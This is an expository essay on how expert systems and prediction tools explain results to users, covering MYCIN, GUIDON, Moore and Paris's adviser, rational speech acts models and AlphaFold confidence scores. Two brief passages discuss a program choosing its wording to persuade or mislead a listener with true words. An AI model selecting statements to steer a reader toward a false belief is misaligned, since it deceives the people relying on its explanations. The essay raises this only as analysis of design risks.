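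Clancey's best-known example is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to a patient under eight years old. A student can easily read the rule but can't learn from it why it holds. He sorted the missing knowledge into support (the justification for a rule), structure (how its concepts relate to one another) and strategy (the plan for using the rules).

The justification for the tetracycline rule is a chain of causes. The drug binds to minerals in growing bones and teeth, the permanent teeth turn black, and people don't want black teeth. The earlier steps are chemistry and medicine, but the last is a fact about people, which Clancey called a social ramification. He remarked that nobody feels a need to ask about it.

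A program that lacked the social fact could still explain the rule well just by printing that tetracycline blackens children's teeth, since any reader knows why that matters. But its builders would have had to choose that effect from everything else the drug does in the body, and they would have chosen it because people mind having blackened teeth. This is the same problem as the grandmother's music collection, except that here the builders can solve it once, when they write the rule.

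The justification also helps a reader see when to break the rule. If the child might die of the infection and no other drug will work, a doctor should prescribe tetracycline and accept the damage to the teeth. A reader who has only the rule can't tell whether it prevents damaged teeth or death. Once she knows about the teeth, she can weigh that damage against the child's life herself, so the program doesn't need a model of how much people care about either.

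MYCIN's other rules needed different kinds of justification. Some rest on definitions or on the identifying features of a bacterium. Others rest on everyday facts, including social ones. For example, a young man may be a military recruit and so live in crowded quarters where disease spreads. MYCIN therefore had a small model of people, but it described patients, not the doctors reading its explanations, so it would not help persuade those doctors.

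The numbers in MYCIN's rules also reflected human judgment. Clancey explains that the certainty factors in causal rules combine the probability of a diagnosis with the benefits and drawbacks of treating for it. A dangerous organism could get a higher number because missing it would be worse. A doctor who read 0.4 as a 40 per cent chance would be wrong, and she couldn't tell that from the printed rule.

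Structure is more purely medical. MYCIN's rules did not record anywhere that *E. coli* is a bacterium. One rule went directly from a white blood cell count below 2.5 to three suspected organisms. To explain the rule, Clancey filled in the missing steps: a low count is a form of immunosuppression, an immunosuppressed patient is a compromised host, and compromised hosts get infections from organisms already in the body, which include the three suspects. These steps are more general than the rule. Clancey argued that they help because they connect the rule to something the reader already understands, such as the picture of infection as an invasion of a patient whose defences are down.

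He tested the idea with a small program that restated MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in a standard story, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies and causes symptoms. For a rule linking alcoholism to one type of meningitis, the program explained that alcoholics can breathe secretions from the mouth and throat into their lungs and are more susceptible to infection. It gave every reader the same story, which worked only for people who knew that the organism lives in the mouth and throat and could travel through the blood from the lungs to the brain's lining.

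A familiar idea can also be false. Medical students learned that bacteria "eat glucose", which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. By 1983 biologists had discredited this account, but Clancey still considered it a useful memory aid. A teaching program that chose explanations by how well students remembered them would have kept it, and students would have made the right diagnosis while believing a false explanation for it.

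Strategy depends most on what people are like. When MYCIN had several rules for the same goal, it tried them in numerical order, which was the order in which the team had entered them. So if a student asked why the program had considered alcoholism before steroids, the true answer was that the alcoholism rule was number 535 and the steroids rule was 543. That answer is useless to someone learning to diagnose. Scott and colleagues had written that a program like MYCIN need not imitate human reasoning, and for giving advice it didn't have to, since a computer can try hundreds of rules in a fixed order. But a student who is going to copy a method needs one that people can carry out, with a plan that narrows the problem quickly.

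Clancey and Reed Letsinger reorganized the rules into a new system, NEOMYCIN, and wrote out the strategy separately in general terms, such as considering common causes before unusual ones. Like doctors, NEOMYCIN asks whether the patient is a compromised host before asking about particular blood counts. The work required knowledge of how people solve problems, but not of any individual. It also took many hours with the people who had written the rules, who had to work out what they had meant. Clancey concluded that "one cannot simply slap an interactive front end" onto a good program and expect it to teach. An interface model would face the same difficulty with MYCIN, since the program did not contain the reasons the model would need to translate.

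### A model of the student

GUIDON addressed part of the problem. *Use of MYCIN's Rules for Tutoring* describes how Clancey left the medical rules unchanged and added material around them. Experts wrote justifications for individual rules. Rule 578, for example, links severe burns to *Pseudomonas*, and its justification describes how bacteria colonize a burn over the first five days. GUIDON also had tutoring rules, which decided what to discuss and how, and a record of topics the student had recently shown interest in. Clancey also planned for the program to plan a lesson for each case, but had not yet implemented this.

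The user model was a record of which of MYCIN's rules the student probably knew. In a sample session, the patient has meningitis and serious burns, and the student suggests three organisms, including *Pseudomonas*. Several of MYCIN's rules point to *Pseudomonas*. Two of them, about white cell counts and infections caught in hospital, also point to *E. coli* and *Klebsiella*, which the student has left out. A tutoring rule therefore sets GUIDON's belief that the student used those two rules at −0.70. Since the burns rule is the only likely source left for the student's answer, another tutoring rule adds 0.40 to GUIDON's belief that the student used that rule. Clancey chose these numbers himself and thought their exact values were unimportant.

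GUIDON then asks which facts point to *E. coli* and *Klebsiella*. The student asks for help, gets a list of options, and picks two correct answers, the white cell count and the hospital infection, and one wrong one. Either the list helped the student remember or the program had underestimated what the student knew.

This is a very limited model of a person. It treats the student's knowledge as a subset of MYCIN's, so it can't represent a mistaken belief or anything the student knows that MYCIN doesn't. It also leaves out what the student finds convincing. Even GUIDON's rule for judging which topics are interesting works from medical data. Clancey expressed his idea of what interests people as a calculation on certainty factors, in which a fact scores 0.90 if it strongly contradicts an earlier conclusion and 0.05 if it adds only insignificant evidence.

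Clancey also kept the teaching knowledge separate from the medical knowledge so that GUIDON could teach other subjects with similar rules. This let a program that contained only medical knowledge work with one that contained some knowledge about students. He reported early experience with GUIDON but did not report a trial of how much students learned from it. The main lesson was that the dialogues became tedious and complicated unless the program was selective about its topics.

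### Calculating the level of detail

In 1982 Jerold Wallis and Shortliffe published a simpler way of being selective. *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge* describes their prototype, which reduces the user model to one main number, the user's rating of their own expertise from 1 to 10. The system's builder scores each medical concept separately for complexity and importance.

Take a chain of causes that runs from A to Z, and a user with expertise E. The program always mentions A and Z. It mentions a concept between them if

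E ≤ complexity ≤ E + 2, or importance ≥ E + 2.

The first condition leaves out concepts that are too simple or too difficult for the user, but the second keeps essential concepts whatever their complexity. When the program leaves out a concept, it links the concepts on either side directly. For example, if A causes B and B causes C, it can leave out B and print that A causes C. A user can ask for more detail, which raises the upper limit on complexity by another two points.

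Wallis and Shortliffe use the example of how hyperparathyroidism (overactive parathyroid glands) causes kidney stones. The table lists the steps from cause to effect and what the program shows each of two users.

| Concept | Complexity | Importance | Expertise 3 | Expertise 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperparathyroidism | 3 | 8 | shown | shown |
| Elevated cyclic AMP (a signalling molecule) | 9 | 1 | – | – |
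| More active osteoclasts (cells that break down bone) | 8 | 1 | – | shown |
| Bone breakdown | 6 | 3 | – | shown |
| Hypercalcemia (too much calcium in the blood) | 3 | 8 | shown | shown |
| More calcium in the urine | 7 | 4 | – | shown |
| Calcium-based kidney stones | 2 | 3 | – | – |
| Kidney stones | 1 | 6 | shown | shown |

The novice, with an expertise of 3, learns that hyperparathyroidism causes hypercalcemia, which causes kidney stones. If she asks for more detail, her upper limit rises from 5 to 7, and the program adds bone breakdown and calcium in the urine. The more expert user, at 6, sees those two steps and osteoclasts without asking. Hypercalcemia is too simple for this user, but it still appears because its importance is two points above the user's expertise.

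Rules have complexity scores too, because the connection between two simple ideas can be complicated. If the program mentions a rule that is too complex for the user, it also prints a short explanation that the builder wrote in advance.

The formula gives odd results at the low end of the scale. A user at level 10 would see only that hyperparathyroidism causes kidney stones, which is reasonable for someone who knows the rest. But a complete beginner would see more than a novice at level 3, because at level 1 any concept with an importance of 3 or more qualifies. The beginner would read about bone breakdown and urinary calcium, which have complexity scores of 6 and 7. Another rule for combining the scores could fix this, but a single number for expertise still couldn't describe a kidney specialist who knows little about bone. Wallis and Shortliffe suggested rating users separately on different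 subjects and correcting the ratings during a conversation, but did not concentrate on either in the prototype.

The program chooses the level of detail by simple arithmetic on the scores, but the scores themselves contain a model of human understanding. Cyclic AMP's complexity score of 9 reflects how difficult people find it rather than a property of the molecule. Importance depends partly on what the reader wants to understand, since the same biochemical detail can be irrelevant to one disease and central to another. The builder makes these judgments for readers in general, and each reader supplies the remaining number, so the program never has to infer anything about her.

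That arrangement relies on people using the controls. MYCIN already let doctors type a number after WHY to get a summary of several rules at once. Wallis and Shortliffe say doctors seldom used it, and they would have preferred a system that recognized when a summary was appropriate. Their prototype still needed users to state their expertise and ask for more detail. An alternative was to give a first answer and repair it through follow-up questions.

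Shortening a causal chain can also hide how uncertain its links are. The builder gave the link from urinary calcium to calcium-based stones a certainty of only 0.5, but the sample explanations present each step as a definite cause of the next, even for the user at level 6. The level of detail suits each reader, but neither can tell which step is uncertain.

### Clancey's second thoughts

Ten years after his article on MYCIN's rules, Clancey no longer thought that a rule had one correct justification. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls that in 1975 he understood every word of the tetracycline rule but not why it was correct. At first he had treated the rule's causal and social background as an objective record of why it was true. By 1993 he preferred to call that background a design rationale, an account of what went wrong when people used an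 earlier version of the model and why they changed it. People could offer any number of reasons for or against a rule as circumstances changed.

He also criticized the assumption that knowledge passes from experts to a program and then to users who lack it. He compared the builders of expert systems to priests who receive the word from above and hand it down as commandments. He came to see explanation as a negotiation in which both parties work out what the problem is and what the expert can contribute. On this view, a better model of the student would not have been enough, because GUIDON still treated MYCIN's rules as the thing to be learned. He still thought the distinction between strategy, structure and support held up.

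If Clancey could have started again, he would have given medical students the original MYCIN before building GUIDON. He would have shown them cases it handled well, then challenged them to find new cases in the clinic that it could not handle and to explain why it failed. The students would have needed to understand the rules well enough to see where they stopped working. They would also have tested the program on real patients who had not been selected to suit its rules.

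## Anticipating misreadings or repairing them: an adviser that answers follow-up questions

By 1993 Clancey thought of explanation as a negotiation between an expert and a user. Johanna Moore of the University of Pittsburgh and Cécile Paris of the University of Southern California had already built a program that could handle a small part of such a negotiation. Earlier designers had tried to give each user the best answer on the first attempt, which required a good user model. Moore and Paris (1992) argued in *Exploiting user feedback to compensate for the unreliability of user models* that a program could work with a poor model if users could tell it that an answer had failed.

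They began from what human advisers do. In a conversation Moore recorded, a student asks a teacher how to store the operators in a calculator program. The teacher suggests giving each operator a code number, with 1 for plus and 2 for minus. The student confuses the codes with precedence, the ranking that makes a calculator multiply before it adds, and thinks plus and minus should both be 1. The teacher explains the difference, the student answers with "Oh" and some mumbling, and the teacher tries another method. A teacher who had foreseen the misunderstanding would have given the fuller explanation first.

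Moore concluded from dialogues like this that experts do not have detailed, correct models of the people they advise. Moore and Paris also cite studies by Pierre Falzon and Béatrice Cahour, who found that experts quickly assign the other person a stereotype, base their answers on it, and revise it when the person's reactions show it is wrong.

### How the program plans an explanation

The program was the explanation component of the Explainable Expert Systems project, a framework for building expert systems. The framework records the goals and design decisions behind an expert system, information that MYCIN's printed rules left out. Moore and Paris's main example is the Program Enhancement Advisor, which recommends improvements to LISP programs. The advisor's explanations depend on four things.

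- A communicative goal is a change that the program wants to bring about in the user, such as knowing a concept or deciding to follow a recommendation.
- A plan operator is a strategy for reaching such a goal. It has an effect, a list of conditions, a main point to express (the nucleus) and sometimes supporting points (satellites).
- An assumption is something about the user that a strategy needs but the user model does not contain.
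- The dialogue history stores the complete plan of every explanation, including its assumptions and the strategies the program considered but did not use.

To persuade a user to do something, one operator looks for a goal that the action would serve and that the user shares, then uses that goal to motivate the action. The planner rejects the option if the action does not serve the goal according to the expert system's knowledge of LISP, which it treats as correct. But it treats the user model as incomplete, so if the model does not list the goal, the planner can still assume that the user shares it and record that assumption.

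Several operators usually fit, and the planner gives each a score:

score(o) = Σ wᵢhᵢ(o).

Each h measures one feature of operator o, such as how many assumptions it needs, how many concepts familiar to the user it mentions, or how long the text will be. The weights w determine how much each feature matters. A weight of −0.9 on assumptions, for example, makes the planner strongly avoid them. Moore and Paris set the weights by hand.

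The user model, like GUIDON's, is a subset of the advisor's own knowledge. It starts with nine concepts that every user is assumed to know, such as "program" and "storage location". The advisor then reads the code that the user wants to improve. If the code contains a function, the advisor infers that the user understands it and the concepts that go with it. Moore and Paris admit that this is too simple, since people sometimes use functions incorrectly, but they expect follow-up questions to make the advisor's wrong inferences harmless.

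### A failed explanation and two repairs

In their sample dialogue, the user wants a program that is easier to read and maintain. The advisor recommends replacing `(SETQ X 1)` with `(SETF X 1)`. Both commands store the value 1 in the variable X, so the user asks why.

The planner now has the goal of persuading the user. It finds six goals that the replacement would serve, from applying this particular change to improving the program as a whole. The user shares two of them, improving the program and making it easier to maintain. The planner picks maintainability because it is more specific. It answers that replacing a command makes code more maintainable if the new one has a more general use. SETF can assign a value to any "generalized variable", whereas SETQ works only on simple variables.

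While composing the sentence about SETF, the planner checks whether the user knows each concept in it. "Assign" and "value" are in the user model, but "generalized variable" is not. In verbose mode the program would define the term, but here it is in terse mode, so it uses the term without defining it and records the assumption that the user knows it.

When the user types "Huh?" without saying what went wrong, the program looks through the plan of its last answer and finds that it assumed the user was familiar with generalized variables. It adopts a new goal, to make the user familiar with them, and three of its strategies for describing a concept apply. None requires a new assumption and their other features are equal, so the program chooses based on how many familiar concepts each one uses.

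| Strategy | Familiar concepts used | Score for familiarity |
|---|---|---|
| Name the broader category and say what is distinctive | 2 | 0.5 |
| Start from a simpler concept and generalize it | 4 | 1.0 |
| Give examples | 2 | 0.5 |

The program chooses the second strategy. It explains that a simple variable is a storage location named by a symbol, and that the idea extends to locations that any access function can name. The user types "Huh?" again. This time no doubtful assumption could explain the confusion, so the program concludes that the description itself has failed. One of its recovery rules is to try examples next, so it offers the two halves of a LISP pair, which the functions CAR and CDR retrieve. It chooses them because the user's code contained both functions. The dialogue ends before the user replies.

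*Requirements for an expert system explanation facility* (Moore and Paris, 1991) shows the same program anticipating the problem when it explains the same replacement to a user who does not know the term. The planner detects the gap and immediately defines a generalized variable as a storage location that any access function can name. Almost the same wording produced the second "Huh?" in the other dialogue. The user model correctly predicted that the user would need a definition, but only the user could show whether this one worked.

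An incorrect user model causes more trouble than an incomplete one. Suppose the model had listed "generalized variable" as a concept the user knew. The planner would have recorded no assumption, so it would not have found the problem when the user said "Huh?" It would have tried another way of explaining the whole recommendation or, if it had no other strategy, shown a menu of questions, including one about generalized variables. The user could still have found the answer, but only by recognizing the right question. An empty model would cause a different problem, because the planner would be making an assumption about nearly every term and "Huh?" could refer to any of them.

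### What the program still had to know about people

Feedback replaced much of the user model, but the program still needed much other knowledge about readers. Moore and Paris derived its plan operators by studying explanations people had given. The operators draw on Rhetorical Structure Theory, an account of what makes a text coherent. The theory defines about 25 relations between neighbouring passages, such as evidence and motivation, and each definition includes the effect the relation can have on a reader's beliefs, desires or intentions. The rule that the program should try examples after an abstract description fails also reflects a view of how people learn.

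Moore and Paris quote a doctor explaining migraine treatment, who uses the word "prophylactically" and immediately defines it. Their planner can do the same, adding a definition when it finds that a sentence needs an unfamiliar term. It also consults the dialogue history to interpret questions, since a bare "Why?" can mean different things depending on the program's previous statements. Moore and Swartout (1989), in *A Reactive Approach to Explanation*, had already used such a record to resolve ambiguous questions.

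None of this is knowledge about LISP, and Moore and Paris reused many of the operators in expert systems for finding faults in a space station and in computer networks, and for helping doctors treat patients in cardiac intensive care. A planner with knowledge only of chemistry could in principle pass its results to a similar explainer, which would supply general knowledge of how people explain things. But the planner would also have to pass on the reasons behind its results, which in the Explainable Expert Systems framework came from the design record.

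The explainer's goals sound like the ones that worried Yudkowsky, since they are states of the user's mind, including being persuaded. The danger is limited because the program chooses from a small library of strategies that people wrote, and scores them on features such as familiar vocabulary, not on how likely the user is to agree. Moore and Paris also require fidelity, meaning that the text must come from the same knowledge that the expert system used to solve the problem. The explainer can choose a poor strategy or omit something important, but it cannot search for whatever sentence would persuade the user. A language model given the same goal would not have those limits.

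### Sparck Jones's doubts about user models

Karen Sparck Jones, a computer scientist at Cambridge, doubted that a program could acquire a detailed user model. In *Realism about user modelling* (1989), she imagined systems with far more ability than any real one had, including fluent conversation, and asked what they could find out about a person.

In one of her examples, a benefits clerk uses a program on behalf of an 89-year-old widow. The clerk types that the widow's pension is 17 pounds and 3 pence and that a priest sometimes gives her 2 pounds. The program might infer that she is honest because she mentioned the pence and the gifts, but someone who mentions threepence may just like accuracy. It might also infer that she is Catholic because she mentioned a priest, but other churches have priests too. She doesn't mention her housing, perhaps because she doesn't know it matters or because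 she is hiding something. The program also receives everything through the clerk, who thinks that women get too much from the benefits system.

Sparck Jones separates decision properties, which the program needs for its main task, from everything else about a person. The widow's age and disability determine her benefit, so the program has to ask about them. Knowing her religion might help the program phrase a disappointing result more tactfully, but her religion would be hard to establish and of little use. Sparck Jones advises designers to concentrate on decision properties and to draw few conclusions from the rest.

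Even with decision properties, a program may resort to guessing. A customer asks a travel program whether he can get to Istanbul by train. He may want to save money, enjoy trains or dislike flying, and each motive suggests a different reply. The program could ask for his motive, but he may have no particular one and find the question irritating. Sparck Jones preferred a list of the trains with their times, types and costs, so that the customer could apply "his own model of himself" without the program needing to know his motive.

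This answers part of Yudkowsky's objection about the grandmother's music collection. When the reader's values matter but the options are few, a program can show each option's attributes and let the reader choose. This approach does not help when the options have thousands of attributes, because the program then has to select some of them. Even with few attributes, someone still has to work out which ones matter to the reader, such as times and costs for travellers.

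Sparck Jones went further in *Tailoring output to the user* (1991), arguing that, apart from what the task requires, "the user is his inputs". A program should respond to what people type and to the earlier conversation, without trying to work out what the individual behind them is like. She noted that people manage many ordinary conversations this way, for example in shops. Her earlier paper mentions transcripts of library staff interviewing people about the literature they need, which suggest that even human experts may not find it useful or possible to model users in much depth. She made an exception for teaching programs like GUIDON, which have to make decisions about the student's knowledge.

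Moore and Paris took her doubts as a reason to rely on feedback, but they did not give up user models. Their planner uses whatever knowledge of the user it has, and without some it could not choose a helpful analogy or find a goal that the user shares. They claimed that this knowledge need not be complete or correct, provided that the program can recover from misunderstandings.

They supported this claim with worked examples, not an experiment. Cawsey (1995), in a review of Moore's book *Participating in Explanatory Dialogues*, noted that the book does not discuss any evaluation of the system. She also questioned its assumptions that computers should explain things the way people do and that adapting to the user necessarily makes an explanation more effective. She saw the same weakness in most work in the field, including her own, and called for studies comparing adaptive programs with non-adaptive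 ones. The worked examples show that the repair mechanism can work as designed, but not how often real users would say "Huh?" or how often they would understand the second answer.

### Predicting what a listener will conclude

A speaker can also try to prevent a misunderstanding by working out what each possible message would lead the listener to believe. *Practical introduction to RSA* (2021) describes the rational speech acts framework as recursive social reasoning, in which speakers choose words and listeners interpret them by reasoning about each other. Frank and Goodman (2012) introduced the basic model, which has three layers, in *Predicting pragmatic reasoning in language games*.

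The literal listener, L0, hears a word w and considers every object that the word is true of equally likely. If |w| is the number of those objects, then for each object r,

L0(r | w) = 1/|w| if w is true of r, and 0 otherwise.

The speaker, S1, prefers words that would lead the literal listener to the right object:

S1(w | r) ∝ exp(α · log L0(r | w)) = L0(r | w)^α.

The number α controls how strongly the speaker favours the more informative word. At α = 0, the speaker picks any true word at random. Frank and Goodman set α to 1. Their model also allows some words to take more effort to say than others, but they treat the effort as constant in their experiment.

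Finally, the pragmatic listener, L1, works backwards from the word to the object that such a speaker probably had in mind:

L1(r | w) ∝ S1(w | r) · P(r),

where P(r) is how likely the listener thought it was, before hearing anything, that the speaker would refer to r.

In a simple example, a speaker has one word to identify a blue square, a blue circle or a green square, all equally likely beforehand. "Blue" and "square" are each true of two objects, while "green" and "circle" are each true of one. To identify the blue circle, the speaker can say "circle", which gives the literal listener a probability of 1 for the right object, or "blue", which gives it 1/2. With α = 1, the speaker says "circle" twice as often as "blue". The table gives the speaker's probabilities for all three objects.

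| Object | "blue" | "green" | "square" | "circle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 1/2 | – | 1/2 | – |
| Blue circle | 1/3 | – | – | 2/3 |
| Green square | – | 2/3 | 1/3 | – |

When the informative speaker names the blue circle, a literal listener picks the right object with probability 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6, or 83 per cent. If the speaker instead chooses either true word at random, the probability is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4, or 75 per cent. The average gain across all the objects is smaller, from 67 per cent for the random speaker to 72 per cent for the informative one, because both words for the blue square are ambiguous and choosing between them doesn't help the listener.

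The speaker gets this improvement from a very small listener model, which contains only the meanings of the words and no beliefs, interests or habits. A domain-restricted system could do the same calculation with technical terms. Suppose two compounds in a route are esters and only one is chiral. To refer to the chiral ester, a planner should use "the chiral compound" rather than "the ester", and it needs only chemistry and a dictionary to work this out.

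Predicting how real listeners will interpret a word requires more than knowing what the word means. Frank and Goodman recruited 745 people online, divided them into three groups, and had each person distribute bets after seeing three objects. The first group bet on which word a speaker would use for a given object, and their average bets closely matched the speaker formula (r = 0.98). The second group bet on which object a speaker meant by a word such as "blue". The third group made the same bet for a word they did not know, which showed which objects stood out when the word's meaning could not guide them.

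The researchers used the third group's bets as P(r), because they had no way to calculate in advance what people would find salient. Combined with the speaker formula, these bets predicted the second group's very well (r = 0.99, or 0.87 without the cases where the model predicted 0 or 100 per cent). Salience alone was not significantly correlated with the listeners' choices. The speaker's half of the theory therefore needs only the meanings of the words, but the listener's half needs data from people about what they find salient. The researchers also tested the model in a game with three objects and one-word messages, which is much simpler than explaining a seven-step synthesis.

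Even the minimal listener model could help a speaker mislead. Suppose the speaker is supposed to name the blue circle but wants the listener to choose the blue square. The word "circle" would give the answer away, so the speaker always says "blue", which is true. A pragmatic listener reasons that someone who meant the circle would probably have said "circle", and so gives the blue square a probability of (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/3), or 60 per cent. The formulas for a helpful speaker and a misleading one differ only in which object's probability the speaker tries to raise. The damage is small here because the speaker has only four words, must use a true one, and knows nothing else about the listener.

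Feedback would make most of this calculation unnecessary. If the listener can ask "Which blue one?", both the informative speaker and the random one eventually communicate the blue circle every time. The listener has to ask the informative speaker less often, in a third of cases instead of half. Prediction therefore matters most when the reader cannot ask, as with a printed report, or when asking takes a lot of time or effort.

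### When the reader does not ask

Both speakers rely on the listener noticing that "blue" is ambiguous. A literal listener sees two blue objects and has an obvious reason to ask which one is meant, but a pragmatic listener also draws inferences from the choice of word. If that listener imagines a more careful speaker, with α = 4, "blue" makes the blue square 89 per cent likely. If the word came from a program that picks any true word, however, the two objects are equally likely. The listener has wrongly taken the choice of word as evidence for the square, and feels no confusion that might prompt a follow-up question.

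The same thing could happen with the LISP advisor. A user might take "generalized variable" to mean a global variable, one that every part of a program can use. The explanation would seem to make sense, so the user would replace SETQ with SETF and move on. The advice would still be good, but the user would misunderstand the reason for it and might apply that mistaken reason elsewhere. Moore and Paris's user model, like GUIDON's, cannot represent a mistaken belief, and they say that their program does not try to detect misconceptions.

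A user's silence could also introduce errors into the user model. Moore and Paris suggest that if the program defines a concept and the user asks nothing further about it, a later version could record that the user now knows it. That record would be false for the user who is thinking of global variables. If a later explanation used the term and the user typed "Huh?", the program would find no assumption to question, because the model already listed the concept as known. Moore and Paris wanted empirical studies of what a program should conclude from users' follow-up behaviour before anyone built more elaborate updating.

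Human teachers sometimes ask questions as well as answer them. At the end of Moore's recorded conversation, the student asks whether to store only the operator and not its precedence. The teacher asks in return whether the student could work out the operator from the precedence. The student says no, because plus and minus have the same precedence, and now has the reason for storing the operator. Cawsey's EDGE allowed something similar by pausing after every sentence so that the user could respond from a menu. Moore and Paris thought it inappropriate for an expert system to test users who had only asked for advice, though they wanted to combine EDGE's approach with their own.

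A chemist about to spend weeks on a synthesis might accept a short test of whether she has understood her planner's list of hazards. If she has misread the list as a sign that step four is safe, she will never ask about step four, because she thinks she already knows the answer. The planner could ask her which steps it had checked for hazards, and her answer would expose the mistake. But only someone who had already guessed how a chemist might misread the list would think of that question.

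## AlphaFold: predictions in a fixed format with confidence scores

AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. It cannot answer follow-up questions, so the people who publish its predictions have to anticipate how biologists might misread them.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, or residues, that folds into a particular shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does, and finding it by experiment can take months. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind released in 2021, predicts the shape from the order of the residues and the sequences of related proteins. If two residues tend to change together across those relatives, they are probably close together in the folded protein. DeepMind trained the program on protein sequences and structures, so it has no model of the people who use its output. Biologists still use its predictions, and the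 public database holds more than 200 million of them. *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database 2025* (Bertoni, Tsenkov and colleagues, 2025) reports over 4.5 million users.

### Coordinates and two confidence scores

Every user gets coordinates for the protein's atoms, a confidence score for each residue, and an expected error for each pair of residues.

The score for each residue is the pLDDT, short for predicted local distance difference test. It estimates another score, the LDDT, which researchers can calculate only when they have an experimental structure to compare with the prediction. As *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions* explains, the LDDT looks at pairs of atoms that are near each other in the experimental structure and measures how well the prediction reproduces the distances between them. If f(δ) is the fraction of distances that are correct to within δ ångströms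 (an ångström, or Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre), then

LDDT = [f(0.5) + f(1) + f(2) + f(4)] / 4.

Suppose a residue has 20 such distances, and the prediction gets 12 of them right to within 0.5 Å, 15 to within 1 Å, 18 to within 2 Å and 19 to within 4 Å. The four fractions average 0.80, or 80 on the 0–100 scale that pLDDT uses. During training, part of the network learned to predict this number from comparisons with crystal structures. It also scores proteins whose structures nobody knows. The feedback came from experiments rather than anyone's opinion of the predictions, so it is the kind that Garrabrant and Shah thought could be nearly independent of people.

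The European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI), which runs the database with DeepMind, colours each residue by its score. EMBL-EBI's online course page *pLDDT* describes how to read the bands. The backbone is the main chain, and the side chains are groups of atoms that stick out from it.

| pLDDT | Colour | Usual meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | Dark blue | Backbone and side chains are accurate |
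| 70–90 | Light blue | Backbone is correct, some side chains are misplaced |
| 50–70 | Yellow | Low confidence |
| Below 50 | Orange | The region has no fixed shape, or the program lacks the information to predict it |

Because the LDDT compares only nearby atoms, it is a poor measure of how distant parts of a protein fit together. The predicted aligned error, or PAE, provides this information. EMBL-EBI's *PAE* defines it for two residues, X and Y, as the expected error in the position of X if the predicted and actual structures were aligned on Y. The database displays the values as a square plot, with dark green for small errors and pale green for large ones.

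An invented protein has two domains, which are compact parts that fold separately. Each domain has 100 residues, and every residue has a pLDDT of 92, so the whole picture is dark blue. The table gives typical PAE values.

| | Aligned on domain A | Aligned on domain B |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the position of domain A | 2 Å | 25 Å |
| Error in the position of domain B | 25 Å | 2 Å |

The shape of each domain is probably right. But 25 Å is nearly the width of a domain this size, so the picture is almost useless as a guide to how the two fit together. The plot shows this as two dark squares along the diagonal and two pale squares in the other corners.

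EMBL-EBI gives the example of mediator of DNA damage checkpoint protein 1. Its two domains appear close together in the predicted structure, but the predicted aligned error (PAE) shows that their relative position is essentially random. A biologist who saw only the picture might plan an experiment around a contact that doesn't exist.

AlphaFold gives the second domain a position whether or not that position is meaningful. If the predicted structure shows the two domains touching, the contact can look like a finding even when it is arbitrary, because the shape alone doesn't show the difference.

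### What the designers knew about biologists

DeepMind's paper *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* argues that predicted coordinates need a well-calibrated confidence measure for each residue to be useful in practice. The researchers checked their measure, pLDDT, against the LDDT on 10,215 recently published, held-out protein chains.

Choosing which score to predict also required some thought about users. For years the organizers of CASP, a contest in which research groups predict structures before seeing the experimental answers, asked entrants to estimate the error in each atom's position. Fadini, Studer and Read (2025), in *Model Quality Assessment for CASP16*, note that this error depends on how the predicted and experimental structures are aligned. AlphaFold 2's developers chose to predict the LDDT, which needs no overall alignment, and CASP later adopted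 the predicted score, pLDDT, as its standard.

Readers can learn the colour convention once. *Practical Outcomes From CASP16 for Users in Need of Biomolecular Structure Prediction* notes that the server for AlphaFold 3, the 2024 version, uses the same colours. AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins combine with each other and with other molecules, but its users still read the same kinds of score.

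EMBL-EBI teaches these conventions in a course for researchers and recommends that they have an undergraduate's knowledge of protein structure before starting. In the exercises, they use the PAE plot to interpret predicted structures and compare their conclusions with those given in the course. EMBL-EBI's staff could write these exercises because they already knew that people misjudge the positions of domains.

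### How well the scores match experiments

Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, compared AlphaFold 2's predictions with crystal structures. They also compared pairs of crystal structures of the same protein in different crystal forms, to see how much two experiments differ. They measured the differences as distances between matching backbone atoms.

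| pLDDT | Median error | Share of errors over 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80–90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70–80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Two experiments | 0.3 Å | 5% |

The score is informative, since errors grow steadily as it falls. But 86 per cent of the residues in the study scored above 90, the band the database colours dark blue, so even a 10 per cent failure rate there produces many errors. By a rough calculation from these figures, that band contained about two thirds of all the errors over 2 Å. The sample was also unusually favourable, because only 36 per cent of residues in human proteins score above 90.

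Whether an error matters depends on what the biologist is doing. An error of 1 Å makes little difference to someone comparing distantly related proteins, but it could mislead someone fitting a drug molecule into a pocket. Side chains often matter most for drugs. Terwilliger and colleagues found that 7 per cent of the side chains they examined in regions with confidence scores above 70 were clearly incompatible with the experimental data, compared with 2 per cent when one experiment was checked against another. The results were no better for residues that the original researchers considered important enough to name in their papers.

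AlphaFold 3's pLDDT is more accurate. Fadini and colleagues assessed 54 groups at CASP16, and all the best estimates came from groups that scored individual atoms instead of whole residues. The leading groups all used AlphaFold 3. The scores also helped software fit predictions to experimental data. On a measure of how useful a prediction is for this fitting, AlphaFold 3's models averaged 13.0 without the scores, 16.3 with an average score for each residue and 17.6 with a score for each atom.

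The scores are less helpful for choosing between predictions. AlphaFold usually produces five candidates and ranks them by an overall confidence score. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* (Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick, 2026) tested the ranking on 100 proteins unlike those in the training data. AlphaFold 3 ranked the most accurate candidate first only about 25 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for a random choice. AlphaFold 2 did so at most 35 per cent of the time. On average, a wrong choice reduced accuracy only slightly because the candidates were usually similar, but occasionally the loss was large.

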